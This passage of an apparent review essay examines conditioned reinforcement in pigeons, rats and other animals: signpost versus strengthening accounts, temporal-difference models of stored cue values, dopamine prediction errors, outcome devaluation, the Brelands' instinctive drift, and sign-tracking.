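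In these experiments the better key kept changing, so the birds had a good reason to use the lights as information. Boutros, Davison and Elliffe (2009), in *Conditional reinforcers and informative stimuli in a constant environment*, kept the division of food constant, which removed that reason. The extra stimuli then made no difference to the birds' overall preference. But stimuli that had accompanied food still briefly affected where the birds pecked next, whatever the correlation with food. This effect is hard to explain by signposting alone, since the birds had nothing new to learn. It was also small, and the lack of any overall effect is hard to reconcile with the view that each light strengthens behaviour as a small helping of food would.

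### Resistance to change

Another argument for the signpost account comes from behavioural momentum theory. In this theory, a stronger response is one that persists better when something disrupts it, such as a large meal before the session. Persistence is measured as the proportion of the earlier rate that remains. If one bird drops from 40 pecks a minute to 20 and another from 20 to 10, their pecking is equally resistant because both have lost half. Pecking is normally more resistant during a signal for frequent food than during a signal for rare food.

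Shahan and Podlesnik (2005), in *Rate of conditioned reinforcement affects observing rate but not resistance to change*, applied this test to observing responses. Pigeons made more of these responses when the responses turned on the signal associated with food more often. But the extra signals didn't make the responses harder to disrupt, whereas extra food would be expected to.

*Conditioned Reinforcement and Response Strength* (Shahan, 2010) bases its case for signposts partly on results like this one. The paper treats the signpost account, which it also calls a means-to-an-end account, as a plausible alternative to the idea that signals strengthen behaviour.

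How much this result proves depends on whether resistance to change is the right measure of reinforcement, and it may not be. In 1990 Nevin and colleagues gave pigeons extra food that didn't depend on pecking. The birds pecked more slowly, but their pecking became more resistant to disruption. So even with food, resistance depends on how much food the situation offers and may have little to do with whether the food follows the response. A signal could therefore reinforce the peck that produces it without making pecking more resistant to disruption. Shahan and Podlesnik's result shows that the signals differ from food in one important respect, but not that they fail to reinforce.

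### If food is a signpost too

Shahan also takes seriously the possibility that food itself doesn't work by strengthening behaviour. Cowie and colleagues tested this in a 2011 experiment, which Cowie, Davison and Elliffe analyse in more detail in *El efecto de la respuesta recién reforzada*. In one condition, whichever key had just produced food, pecks on the left key produced the next food much sooner (on a variable interval of 5 seconds) than pecks on the right (50 seconds). After eating, the pigeons went to the left key, even when they had just earned the food on the right.

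At every point after a food delivery, however, the pigeons slightly preferred the key that had just produced the food. This preference grew when the same key produced food several times in a row. Its size differed between conditions in a way that a brief strengthening effect can't easily explain, although it looks like strengthening. Memory errors might contribute, because a bird that sometimes confuses which key produced which food will behave as if the keys differed less than they do.

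Work with people supports the same conclusion. In *Discriminative control of choice by reinforcers in children and adults*, Jimenez-Gomez and colleagues (2025) had two children and 18 university students touch one of two images on a screen. The chance that the next reinforcer would come from the same place as the last was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the condition. Participants' choices followed these probabilities. When the chance was 10%, they tended to switch, but if reinforcers had simply strengthened the responses that produced them, participants would have stayed where they had just succeeded.

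Even if food guides behaviour mainly as a signal, food and lights aren't equivalent. A pigeon has to want grain before information about grain is useful to it, and Cowie and colleagues accept that food has a biological importance that other events lack. The theory explains how the bird finds food, but not why it wants food or whether it could come to want a light in the same way.

Recent work also suggests that other signals can matter more than lights. In *Divided control by past behavior, present stimuli, and future outcome value*, Gomes-Ng, Austin and colleagues (2026) let pigeons choose between two food deliveries after 8 seconds and six after 48 seconds. The key a bird chose signalled which outcome was coming, and on some trials flickering colours did too. After 30 sessions, the experimenters added trials in which the two signals conflicted. For example, a bird that had pecked the key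 for the large, slow outcome might see the colour for the small, quick one.

While they waited for food, the birds relied strongly on which key they had just pecked and much less on the colour that had been showing when they pecked it. The colour showing during the wait had some influence, mostly later on. A colour can therefore be a good predictor and still have little effect if the bird already has another predictor. Signals for the outcome the birds preferred also had more influence. The birds preferred the small, quick outcome, even though the other gave three times as much food and each trial took the same total time.

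### Does the number of signals matter?

The theory of conditioned reinforcement doesn't require every extra signal to add value. In Fantino, Freed and colleagues' *Choice and conditioned reinforcement* (1991), the experimenters shortened the first link on one of two chains, so that its signal appeared much more often. They made the same change in a pair of tandem schedules, which had no distinct signals. When the two outcomes were equal, the birds' preference was about the same with and without the signals, so the higher rate of signals had no effect of its own. When the outcomes were unequal, the birds' preferences were stronger with the signals, as delay-reduction theory predicts.

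*The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007), a review by Fantino and Romanowich, concludes from several studies that adding more signals during the wait for food can make a bird peck faster during that wait, but doesn't make it more likely to choose the side with the extra signals. If anything, the bird tends to prefer the other side. Fantino and Romanowich find this unsurprising because the added signals don't mark any reduction in the time to food.

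This seems to contradict the experiment by Shahan and colleagues, in which birds preferred the key that produced more signals. But in that observing experiment, each signal took the bird from not knowing whether food was available to knowing that it was. In the studies that Fantino and Romanowich review, the additional signals came when the bird was already on its way to food, and they didn't indicate any further improvement. Both sets of results fit the idea that a signal has to mark an improvement to be worth working for, and that more signals attract more pecking only if each one marks an improvement. Delay-reduction theory would still need an extra term to predict the exact shares that Shahan and colleagues found.

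### Keeping the time to food constant

Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, ran the experiment that is hardest to explain with a simple signpost account, and it is also hard to explain with theories based only on time. They trained four pigeons on two three-link chains that had the same first and last colours but different middle colours. At first each chain ended in food half the time. Then they made one chain always end in food and the other never.

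A pigeon couldn't tell from the first colour which chain it was in, and its overall chance of food was still one half, but the birds pecked faster in the first link than before. Three of the four pecked faster there than in the last link, just before food was due. Bell and Williams attribute this to the middle colour. Pecking in the first link now had a one-in-two chance of producing a colour that guaranteed food, whereas previously it could only produce colours that left food uncertain.

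The first colour meant the same thing in both phases, so it should have had the same effect in both if colours merely guide the bird by showing what lies ahead. The consequence of pecking had changed. One could defend the signpost account by arguing that the new middle colours were useful because they let the bird relax when no food was coming. The birds did peck less at the middle colour for the unrewarded chain. They also pecked less in that chain's last link, although the last link had the same colour in both chains, so they must have remembered the middle colour. But saving effort later seems a rather weak reason to peck so much harder at the start.

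Delay-reduction theory could explain part of the result. A colour that guarantees food marks a shorter expected wait than one followed by food only half the time, even if both are equally far from the end of the chain. But the other middle colour marks a correspondingly longer wait, so on average the first-link pecks brought no greater reduction in expected wait than before. The theory can explain the extra pecking only by giving signals of a shorter wait more weight than signals of a longer one, and it needs the same assumption to explain the observing experiments.

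The pigeon experiments can't show whether the birds had come to value such a colour for its own sake, as Rigoli would hold, because the food was still available and the birds still wanted it.

The signpost and conditioned-reinforcement accounts have also moved closer together. *Conditioned reinforcement and information theory reconsidered* (Shahan and Cunningham, 2015) measures a signal by how much it reduces uncertainty about the time to food. In a simple version, a signal carries log₂(T/t) bits, where t is the time to food once the signal is on. In the earlier example with T at 45, the 10-second signal carries 2.17 bits and the 20-second signal 1.17. If pigeons divided their pecks in proportion to bits, the left key would get 0.65 of them, or 0.80 with T at 25. Fantino's rule gives 0.58 and 0.75. Under both formulas, a shorter first link should make the bird choosier, so a pigeon that becomes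 choosier could be responding to information about food or to a reinforcer whose strength comes from the shorter wait.

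## Rats that worked for the signal of a spoiled food

The pigeons were hungry and the grain was good, so a coloured key could have appealed to them only because of the grain. Parkinson, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Acquisition of instrumental conditioned reinforcement is resistant to the devaluation*, tested whether a signal keeps any appeal once the food is no longer worth having. Their rats first learned that a cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave the rats sugar water together with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Rigoli reports that when the rats were finally given a lever that produced only the cue, they still pressed it.

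The lever was new to the rats, so an old habit can't explain why they pressed it. A rat that wanted the cue only for the sugar, and that combined what it knew about the cue and the sickness, would not have pressed the lever.

Burke, Franz and colleagues ran a similar test with flavoured sugar pellets in *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (2007). Over two to three weeks, 11 rats learned that a 30-second cue came with three pellets. One group then ate the pellets in their home cages and was injected with lithium chloride straight afterwards. The other group was injected on the same days but ate the pellets on the days between. Both groups were ill equally often, but only the first became ill right after eating the pellets. After two or three rounds, the rats in that group stopped eating them, which showed that the devaluation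 had worked.

The experimenters then removed the food cup from the chamber and added a lever and a chain. One turned on the food cue for one second, and the other turned on a control cue. Over three half-hour sessions, the rats worked more for the food cue, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Burke and colleagues found no sign that rats refusing the pellets worked less for the cue than those still eating them.

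With only 11 rats in two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in pressing. But 12 more rats, which served as controls for a brain operation, gave the same result, which agrees with that of Parkinson and colleagues. There was also no food cup for a pellet to land in, which makes it harder to argue that the rats pressed because they expected pellets.

### How a stored value can outlast the food

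The pressing could come from cached values that the rats had stored through temporal-difference learning. If V is the stored value of a situation, the learner calculates a prediction error each time it moves from one situation to the next:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now).

Here r is the reward it receives on the way, and γ is the discount on later reward. The first two terms are what the learner now has reason to expect, and V(now) is what it expected a moment ago. If things have turned out better than expected, the error is positive. The learner then corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

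new V(now) = V(now) + αδ.

Suppose a rat presses a lever, hears a tone and gets food worth 1, with γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5. The estimated values of the press and the tone both start at 0, and the learner updates them in the order of events. On the first trial, the press leads to a tone still worth 0, so the press's value stays at 0. The tone then leads to food, which produces an error of 1 and raises the tone's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the press leads to a tone worth 0.5, so the error is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and the press's value rises to 0.225. The tone's value then moves half of the remaining distance to 1 and reaches 0.75.

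After the third trial, the tone is worth 0.875 and the press 0.45. Suppose the experimenter now spoils the food, so it is worth 0 from the fourth trial on.

| Trial | Worth of the food | Error at the press | Press value | Error at the tone | Tone value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.338 | 0.619 | −0.875 | 0.438 |
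| 5 | 0 | −0.225 | 0.506 | −0.438 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.309 | 0.352 | −0.219 | 0.109 |

Neither estimate changes while the rat is falling ill in its home cage between the third and fourth trials, because the learner corrects an estimate only when it experiences the situation being estimated, and no one has played the tone. A planner calculates a value of 0 for both the tone and the press as soon as the food is worth 0, even before it has heard the tone without getting good food.

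From the fourth trial on, the tone loses half its value at each presentation. The press still gains value on the fourth trial, because it leads to a tone that began the trial with its old value of 0.875, which is higher than the press's own value. The press starts to lose value on the fifth trial.

The rats in the experiments had no history with the lever, so the value of a press starts at 0, while the tone starts at 0.875. The first press produces the tone, for an error of 0.9 × 0.875 = 0.788, and the value of a press rises to 0.394. The tone then drops to 0.438. On the second press the error happens to be exactly 0, so the value of a press stays at 0.394, and after that it falls to 0.295 and then 0.197. A stored value can therefore reinforce a response that has never produced food, but it shrinks in the process.

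In the 12 control rats, the preference for the response that produced the food cue grew over three days of testing, whereas for a learner with α = 0.5 the cue would have been nearly worthless after ten presentations. But that learner would also have learned the cue's meaning in a handful of trials, and these rats had weeks of training. With α = 0.01, a cue's value reaches about 0.78 after 150 pairings, and a new press that produces the cue keeps gaining value for roughly the first hundred presentations. A slow learner with stored values would therefore also show a growing preference. The measure could also rise because the rats stopped working for the control cue sooner.

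In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats learned which of two levers to press for sucrose pellets when a particular stimulus was present. Lithium chloride then made some of them ill and put them off the pellets. These rats still pressed the correct lever as much as the others while no pellets came, but pressed less once the presses produced pellets again. The rats were performing a trained habit rather than learning a new response to earn a cue, so a stored tendency to respond may have mattered more than a stored estimate of value. Either kind of learning would keep a rat pressing until it experienced the consequences again.

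### Something good, or that flavour in particular

Burke and colleagues used a version of a procedure called blocking to separate a cue's link with something good in general from its link with one particular food.

In ordinary blocking, a light already predicts food perfectly when the experimenter adds a sound to it and gives the same food. The rat learns little about the sound because the food is no surprise. The Rescorla-Wagner rule, an older model of conditioning that Fernando and colleagues describe, explains this much as temporal-difference learning does. Under this rule, a cue gains strength in proportion to the gap between what the food can support and what all the cues present already predict. If the food can support a strength of 1 and the light already predicts all of it, the gap is 1 − 1 = 0, so the sound gains no strength.

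Burke and colleagues used pellets of two flavours that rats liked equally. One light came before banana, for example, and the other before grape. They then played a new sound with each light, and banana followed both combinations. The banana light already predicted banana, so the sound played with it added no information. After the grape light and its sound, the food was just as good as expected but had a different flavour. A rat could therefore learn that this sound predicted banana without learning that it predicted a better reward.

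Five rats could then work for these cues. They worked more for the banana sound than for the sound that had added no information, and about as much as for an ordinary food cue. A learner that stores only one value per cue can't do this. The grape light already predicted the full value of the pellets, so both sounds should have a stored value of 0. The rats must have known which food the banana sound signaled, and worked for the sound because they wanted that food.

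The group tested this directly in a companion experiment published in 2008. When they devalued the food, intact rats stopped working altogether for the cue that signalled only a flavour, although rats had still worked for an ordinary cue after its food was spoiled. Rats seem able to use both stored values and planning, and the training determines which of the two they can use for a particular cue.

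Brain damage also separates the two. Rats with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, worked normally for the ordinary cue but not for the flavour-only one. Rats with damage centred on the basolateral amygdala, a cluster of cells deeper in the brain, wouldn't work even for the ordinary cue, although they had learned to respond to it as a signal of food just as well as the others. This is a problem for the signpost account, because the rats evidently knew what the cue signalled but still wouldn't work for it. The amygdala damage often spread into a neighbouring part of that structure, so it is less certain which cells mattered.

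Burke and colleagues saw no drop in rats' work for an ordinary cue after the food it signalled was devalued. If such a cue has a general value and a flavour value that add up, devaluation should remove the flavour value and work should drop partway. The rats also worked about as much for a cue with only the flavour value as for a cue with both. Perhaps either value is enough to get a rat pressing. With groups this small, it is also possible that the values do add up and the experiments failed to detect it.

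Illness spoils one food but leaves the rat hungry, so a signal that "something good is coming" is still worth something, because most food is still good to a hungry rat. Lingawi, Berman and colleagues (2022), in *Sensory-Specific Satiety Dissociates General and Specific Pavlovian-Instrumental Transfer*, took away the hunger. They played the cue while rats worked at levers they already knew, and measured whether the rats pressed harder and on which lever. A cue for one food normally makes hungry rats press harder for a different food. This effect disappeared after an hour of free eating, even when the rats had filled up on a third food that had never been paired with the cue or the lever.

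By contrast, rats that were full of a food still favoured the lever that earned it when they heard that food's cue. This is nearly the reverse of what Burke and colleagues found, where the cue's general value survived devaluation but its link to a particular food did not. Some of the difference probably comes from the tasks. A cue can remind a rat of a lever whether or not the rat wants the food, but a rat that works to produce a cue has to want something. The rest may come from how the experimenters devalued the food.

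We therefore can't assume that the rats in Parkinson and colleagues' experiment would also have pressed on a full stomach. If they had stopped, we couldn't conclude much, because a meal can make rats work less in general. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, eight rats pressed less for pellets after a large meal of those pellets and also after a meal of ordinary chow.

### A signal for a signal

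The psychologist Robert Rescorla tested a cue that was paired with another cue instead of with food. Rats first learned that a light came before food. Then a tone came before the light, without food, until the rats responded to the tone as they did to the light. Psychologists call the light a first-order cue and the tone a second-order cue. When the experimenters then devalued the food, the rats stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone.

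The tone kept its value when the light lost its own, even though the tone had only ever signalled the light. The rats had learned that the tone led to something good, at a time when the light was good, but not that it led to food. In the temporal-difference model, the tone takes its value from the light exactly as the new lever took its value from the tone. With the light at 0.875, the tone rises to 0.394 on its first pairing, and it stays there when the food later loses its value.

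A planner could still have traced the tone to the light and the light to the food, and so given the tone a value of 0. Apparently the rats didn't do this, or their response didn't depend on it. But stored values don't easily explain the whole experiment either. The light also had a stored value, which illness should have left unchanged, yet the rats stopped responding to the light. So they must have taken the state of the food into account for the light.

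The light lost its effect in Rescorla's experiment but the cue kept its effect in that of Parkinson and colleagues, perhaps because the two experiments measured different behavior. Rescorla recorded the rats' conditioned response when the cue came on, such as preparing for food, while Parkinson and colleagues recorded what rats would do to make the cue come on. A rat that doesn't want the food may have no reason to prepare for it but still be drawn to press for the cue. As Rigoli notes, no one has yet spoiled the food and then let rats work for a second-order cue, so it is only a guess that they would.

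The order of training also matters. In second-order training, the light already has value when the rats learn that the tone precedes it. If the two cues are paired before any food is given, the first cue in the pair should have no stored value, because the second was worth nothing then. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, the experiment described in the opening section, rats didn't press for such a cue, even though they can infer from it that food is coming.

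Fear conditioning gives a similar result. Rats learned that one cue came before an electric shock, and then that a second cue came before the first. The experimenters presented the first cue without shock until it no longer frightened the rats, but the second cue still did. Rigoli takes this to mean that animals avoid such cues for their own sake as well as for what they predict. A stored-value account also predicts this result. The rats lost their fear of the first cue without hearing the second, so the second cue's stored value was out of date.

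### Dopamine and the error

If an animal learns from prediction errors, the leading candidate for carrying them in its brain is the chemical messenger dopamine. Cells in the midbrain release it into the striatum, which helps to select actions. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from such cells in monkeys. The cells fired when juice arrived without warning. Once a signal regularly came before the juice, they fired at the signal and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dipped at the time it was due.

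This fits the worked example, in which the first food gives an error of 1, food that the tone fully predicts gives an error near 0, and worthless food on the fourth trial gives −0.875. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the classic view, with support from several species and tasks. On this view, the rat works for a spoiled food's cue because the press turns on the cue, the cue's stored value produces a burst of dopamine, and the burst strengthens the press.

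Recent dopamine recordings are consistent with the direction of the signal. In *Characterization of nucleus accumbens dopamine dynamics during positive and negative operant reinforcement*, Chow, Pilz and colleagues (2026) trained rats to press one lever for a food pellet, another for 15 seconds with a companion, and a third to avoid or escape a shock. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, rose when the lever for food or company slid into the chamber and fell when the shock warning began. It also rose gradually just before the rats pressed for food or company.

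The size of the signal is harder to explain. Some sessions offered only food, while later ones mixed food, company and shock trials. The food lever should be a bigger improvement for a rat that may be about to get a shock than for one that gets food on every trial, so the error should be larger in the mixed sessions. In those sessions, the dopamine response was somewhat larger for company but only about half as large for food. The mixed sessions always came last, so the rats' longer experience may have contributed. A fading sensor can't fully explain the smaller response to food, because the response to company grew. Chow and colleagues wanted to compare good and bad outcomes, not test the error equation. A proper test would vary how likely the food was.

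Costa and colleagues present a more direct challenge, because they found that dopamine responded to prediction errors when there was no value to predict. Fourteen rats experienced pairs of neutral cues without food, and each first cue was always followed by the same second cue. In the temporal-difference equation, r is 0 and every V is 0, so the error should be 0 throughout, but dopamine rose at each cue. The response faded as the cues became familiar, and it faded faster and further for the second cue of each pair, which the first cue predicted.

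The classic view could still hold if novelty is mildly rewarding. The first cue would then come to predict the small reward of the second, and the response to the second would shrink. When the experimenters reversed the order within each pair in another five rats, the response to the formerly second cue returned immediately. Novelty could explain this too, because nothing now predicted that cue.

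In six further rats, the experimenters exchanged the second cues between the two pairs. Each first cue was still followed by a familiar cue, so the expected novelty was about the same as before. Only the cue's identity was wrong, and the dopamine response returned. An error in a single number can't explain this, unless an unfamiliar combination of familiar cues is also rewarding. Costa and colleagues conclude that dopamine signals errors about what is happening as well as errors about how good it is. Burke and colleagues' rats would have needed an error about what was happening to learn that their sound meant banana, since the pellets were as good as expected and only the flavour was a surprise.

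Costa and colleagues then paired the second cue of one pair with food. In a final test, rats visited the food port more during the first cue of that pair, which had never itself been paired with food, than during the first cue of the other pair. Dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflected this inferred value. Shutting down part of the orbitofrontal cortex disrupted both the inference and the dopamine response that depended on it. So dopamine also seems to reflect the results of something like planning. When a reward's value changes, dopamine changes too, and *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release* likewise attributes this to both stored values and planning.

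Correlations of this kind don't show what dopamine does. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, experimenters artificially activated rats' dopamine cells during learning. If dopamine just added value to whatever came before it, the preceding cues should have become valuable. They didn't, but the rats did learn which events followed them. This is a problem for the idea that a dopamine burst at the cue strengthens the press. Cues could still have stored values if those values depend on some other signal, or on dopamine in combination with something else.

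### An outdated estimate or a new end

Rigoli takes the spoiled-food experiment as proof that the cue has become part of the rats' reward function, so that they seek it for its own sake. He suggests that evolution may have favoured learning to value cues this way because it simplifies decisions.

The argument assumes that the rat decides by predicting the possible outcomes and evaluating each with its reward function. If the food's reward is now 0 and such a rat still presses, the cue itself must have a positive reward. But the rat may not have planned as far as the food. Results with the flavour-only cue show that rats can take a food's current value into account, and their indifference to devaluation with an ordinary cue suggests that they don't always do so.

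A third possibility lies between these two. Chess programs usually can't search to the end of the game, so they look some moves ahead and then use a rough estimate of the position they have reached. A rat might do the same, looking ahead as far as the cue and using a stored value of 0.875. For that decision, the estimate acts as a reward, and the cue could fairly be said to function as an end. But the estimate is still about food, and if the rat looked one step further, the food's new value would replace it.

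This suggests a test that doesn't require spoiling any food. Two levers deliver food worth 1 after the same delay, but only one also sounds the tone, which gives the rat no information it could use. Ignoring the discount, if the tone is an end worth 0.3, the lever with the tone is worth 1.3 and the other is worth 1. If the tone has only a stored value, both levers are worth 1, because that value is an estimate of the same food and adding it would count the food twice. A lasting preference for the lever with the tone would support Rigoli. The silent lever would have to predict its food equally well, since pigeons will give up food for a colour that removes uncertainty.

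Rigoli mentions a fairly similar gambling experiment with an unpleasant cue. People avoided options that paid money when the payment appeared together with a stimulus previously paired with punishment. The stimulus seems to have made the money less attractive. But people may also have suspected that the punishment would return, in which case they were avoiding the punishment the stimulus predicted.

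Rigoli's reading of the second-order cue has the same weakness as his reading of the spoiled food. He concludes that because the tone kept its effect after the food was devalued, it had become an incentive and was no longer a means to food. The rats weren't using the tone to get food they wanted, but they would have behaved the same way if the tone's stored value had not been updated since the light was good. A stored value is harder to correct, and so more likely to be wrong, when the cue is further from the food, but that distance doesn't make it a different kind of value.

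Recording dopamine at the cue after devaluation wouldn't show which reading is right either. In the error equation, the cue can contribute through r if it is rewarding in itself, or through γV(next) if it has a stored value. The first press produces an error of 0.788 if the cue has a stored value of 0.875, and 0.8 if the cue is itself a reward worth 0.8. With α = 0.5, the press is then worth 0.394 or 0.4, a difference too small for any experiment on rats to detect.

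As the opening section explained, it takes further experience to tell whether the cue is a fixed end or has a stored value. If it is a fixed end, the value of pressing rises to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75, then settles at 0.8 for life. If it has a stored value, the value of pressing stays at 0.394 for one more trial and then fades to nothing. Since real rats learn more slowly than the model, the experimenter should first spoil the food and then play the cue alone several hundred times in the test chamber. With α at 0.01, 500 presentations would leave less than one percent of a stored value. The rat should get a new lever that produces the cue only after these presentations. Parkinson and colleagues gave their rats the lever before any stored value had been removed.

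## Animals that held on to the token instead of trading it

Wolfe's chimpanzees parted with their chips as soon as they could buy food, but a raccoon in Arkansas found this much harder. Keller and Marian Breland, psychologists who trained animals for fairs, zoos and television commercials, wanted the raccoon to drop coins into a piggy bank. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports that the raccoon soon learned to pick up a coin for food. When it then had to drop the coin into a small metal box, it rubbed the coin against the inside, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When the Brelands required two coins, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing never brought food, but it got worse over time, and the Brelands gave up on the display.

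They had the same trouble with pig after pig. A pig had to carry large wooden coins to a bank several feet away, usually four or five for each helping of food. At first it ran back and forth eagerly. Over the following weeks it began to drop the coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and didn't earn enough food for the day.

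The Brelands first suspected that the pig wasn't hungry enough, but making it much hungrier didn't help. They concluded that hunger makes the problem worse. That may be right, but the pig was getting slower every day anyway, so how much the extra hunger contributed is unclear.

### Was the raccoon a miser?

The Brelands called the rubbing miserly, and of the animals so far, this raccoon looks most like one that had come to value a token for itself. That would require more than a high stored value for the coin, because the stored value is an estimate of the food, and the raccoon gets the food only by letting go. If food is worth 1 and each second of delay takes a tenth off its value, dropping the coin now is worth 1 and rubbing it for another second before dropping it is worth 0.9, however high the coin's stored value is.

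Holding on to a coin is worthwhile only if each second of holding is itself rewarding by more than 0.1. If a raccoon's taste for holding coins is fixed, a reward that justifies holding on for one second also justifies the next, so the raccoon should never let go. The real raccoon eventually did, so its behaviour looks more like an urge that wears off for a while than a settled preference for coins over food.

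The pigs were even less like misers. A pig that wanted to have the coin could have held it in its mouth, but these pigs kept dropping theirs. They seem to have wanted to do something with the coin, and they did what pigs do when they dig for food.

Two groups of chickens behaved similarly. In one display, a chicken pulled a loop to release a plastic capsule, which rolled down a slide, and then earned food by pecking the capsule off the end. About a fifth of the chickens instead dragged capsules back into the cage and pounded them on the floor, which earned them nothing. Almost all of these chickens had pecked correctly while the capsules lay still, and began grabbing only when the capsules rolled towards them.

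The other chickens earned food by swinging a small bat at a ball from inside a cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the birds ran after the ball and pecked it all over the field. They had never been able to reach the ball before, so they can't have learned to chase it through reinforcement.

The Brelands named this instinctive drift. If an animal has strong inborn behaviours similar to the one it has been taught, its behaviour will drift towards them as training goes on, even if it loses food as a result. A raccoon, for example, rubs and dips a crayfish, which may help to remove the shell, and a chicken hammers at seed pods and insects. The Brelands thought their colleagues had wrongly assumed that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species don't matter, and that any response can be attached to any stimulus about equally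 well. In CattleDog Publishing's interview *Marian Breland Bailey interprets misbehavior of organisms*, Marian Breland Bailey recalled that biologists and anthropologists welcomed the paper, while critical behaviour analysts, and at first Skinner too, thought the couple were abandoning the field.

Skinner attributed useless behaviour to coincidence. As Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe his explanation, food that arrives regardless of what an animal does will sometimes happen to follow a particular movement. The animal then repeats the movement, which makes further coincidences more likely. The Brelands accepted that this might explain one of their chickens, which only had to stand on a platform for 15 seconds but scratched at it the whole time. It explains the pigs poorly, because they had already learned to carry the coin straight to the bank, which brought food sooner than rooting did.

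Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) thought the Brelands' cases looked more like Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another and responds to the signal whether or not responding does any good. This would explain why practice made things worse. Food followed every coin a pig delivered, so the more coins it delivered, the more closely it associated coins with food and the more it treated them as something to root up.

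### Rats with ball bearings

The Brelands reported selected cases from a business, without control groups. *A study of misbehavior* (Boakes, 1978) examined the problem in the laboratory. Rats learned to fetch ball bearings and drop them down a hole for food or water. Many were slow to let go of the balls and often tried to chew them first.

Boakes then varied the reinforcer and the ball. The rats tended to take longer to deliver a ball when working for food than for water. They also took longer with nylon balls than with steel ones, perhaps because nylon is nicer to chew. If the rats were slow only because the task was awkward, the type of reinforcer should have mattered less.

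One result conflicts with the Brelands' conclusion about hunger. Boakes varied how long the rats had gone without food or water and how much they received just before a session. Neither change detectably affected delivery times, though both affected other parts of the rats' performance. A new group of rats gave similar results. Either hunger matters more in pigs than in rats, or the Brelands mistook an effect of more training for an effect of hunger.

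Boakes concluded that two relations were competing. The ball was paired with food, so the rat treated it somewhat like food. Dropping the ball also produced food, so the rat had a reason to let go. Both relations hold for any token that an animal has to hand over, and Boakes couldn't explain why earlier token experiments hadn't reported similar behavior. Moos, the chimpanzee who swept each new chip to the floor without stopping to grasp it, showed no tendency to hold on to the tokens.

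### Rats that go to the signal

A ball bearing is both a signal of food and something the rat has to deliver. A simpler experiment removes the delivery. A lever slides into the chamber for eight seconds, and then food arrives in a tray some distance away. Pressing the lever does nothing, but some rats, called sign-trackers, run to it and nibble or press it until it goes away, and only then go to eat. Others, called goal-trackers, go straight to the tray when the lever appears and wait there. Many rats do some of each.

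In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), Flagel, Clark and colleagues used two lines of rats bred over twenty generations for high or low activity in unfamiliar surroundings. The active line reliably became sign-trackers and the inactive line goal-trackers. Both learned at the same rate, so the lever seems to have predicted food equally well for both. Rats that received levers and food at unrelated times learned neither response.

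The experimenters then stopped the food and gave the rats two holes to poke their noses into. A poke in one hole made the lever appear briefly, and a poke in the other did nothing. Rats of both lines poked the working hole more than rats for which the lever had never signalled food, but the difference was larger in the sign-trackers. With nine or ten rats in each group, this last comparison was only just statistically significant.

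A much larger experiment supports it. In *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits*, King, Tripi and colleagues (2021) gave the same kind of test to 1,528 rats of mixed ancestry. All types of rat worked to make the lever appear, and sign-trackers worked hardest. How strongly rats had tracked the lever in training accounted for 38% of the variation in presses per lever appearance among males and 48% among females, but much less of the variation in how often they poked to make the lever appear.

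Sign-tracking only modestly predicted poking a hole to bring the lever back, but this weaker relationship is more informative because the poke is a new response. Pressing the lever once it appears is sign-tracking again, so the two measures should be related. King and colleagues also found that sign-tracking for food was largely unrelated to how rats responded to cocaine or to a floor on which they had received it, which suggests that sign-trackers don't simply respond strongly to every cue.

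A rat can also change from a goal-tracker to a sign-tracker. In *Individual Differences in the Attribution of Incentive Salience to a Pavlovian Alcohol Cue*, a lever signalled alcohol over 24 sessions. Some rats would have counted as goal-trackers after ten sessions but were sign-trackers by the end. These rats then worked for the lever about as much as those that had tracked it from the start, while the remaining goal-trackers didn't work for it at all. Like the Brelands' pigs, the rats that switched became more drawn to the signal with more training.

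Experiments that spoil the food give less settled results. *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports its main finding in its title. According to *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model of sign-tracking vs. goal-tracking behaviour*, other groups have also found that sign-trackers are less sensitive to devaluation and to extinction, but Derman and colleagues have disputed this. If the difference holds up, sign-trackers behave more like learners that use stored values, and goal-trackers more like planners. That would help explain why the behavior of rats in different laboratories, or even in the same cage, seems to fit different accounts.

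### Dopamine in the two kinds of rat

If dopamine carries prediction errors, it should come to respond to the lever in every rat that learns what the lever predicts. Flagel and colleagues measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six days of training, in five rats from each selectively bred line. In sign-trackers, the response to the lever grew and the response to the food shrank, as the theory predicts. Goal-trackers showed no such shift, and their response to the food stayed as large as before. Ordinary rats that were sign-trackers or goal-trackers showed the same patterns, so selective breeding wasn't the cause.

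In another experiment, rats from both lines trained for seven sessions under a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, and they responded less while drugged. In an eighth session without the drug, the goal-trackers went to the tray as if they had trained normally, but the line that usually tracks the lever still didn't approach it. Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain this, because the drug had also kept the goal-trackers from practising, and they had learned anyway.

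So a rat can learn what a signal predicts without the dopamine response that usually goes with wanting the signal. This is hard to reconcile with a pure signpost account, because two rats with the same information can differ in how hard they work for the signal. The separation between learning and wanting isn't complete, since goal-trackers also did some work for the lever in the poking test. The recordings also came from only one part of the brain, and goal-trackers may have prediction errors elsewhere.

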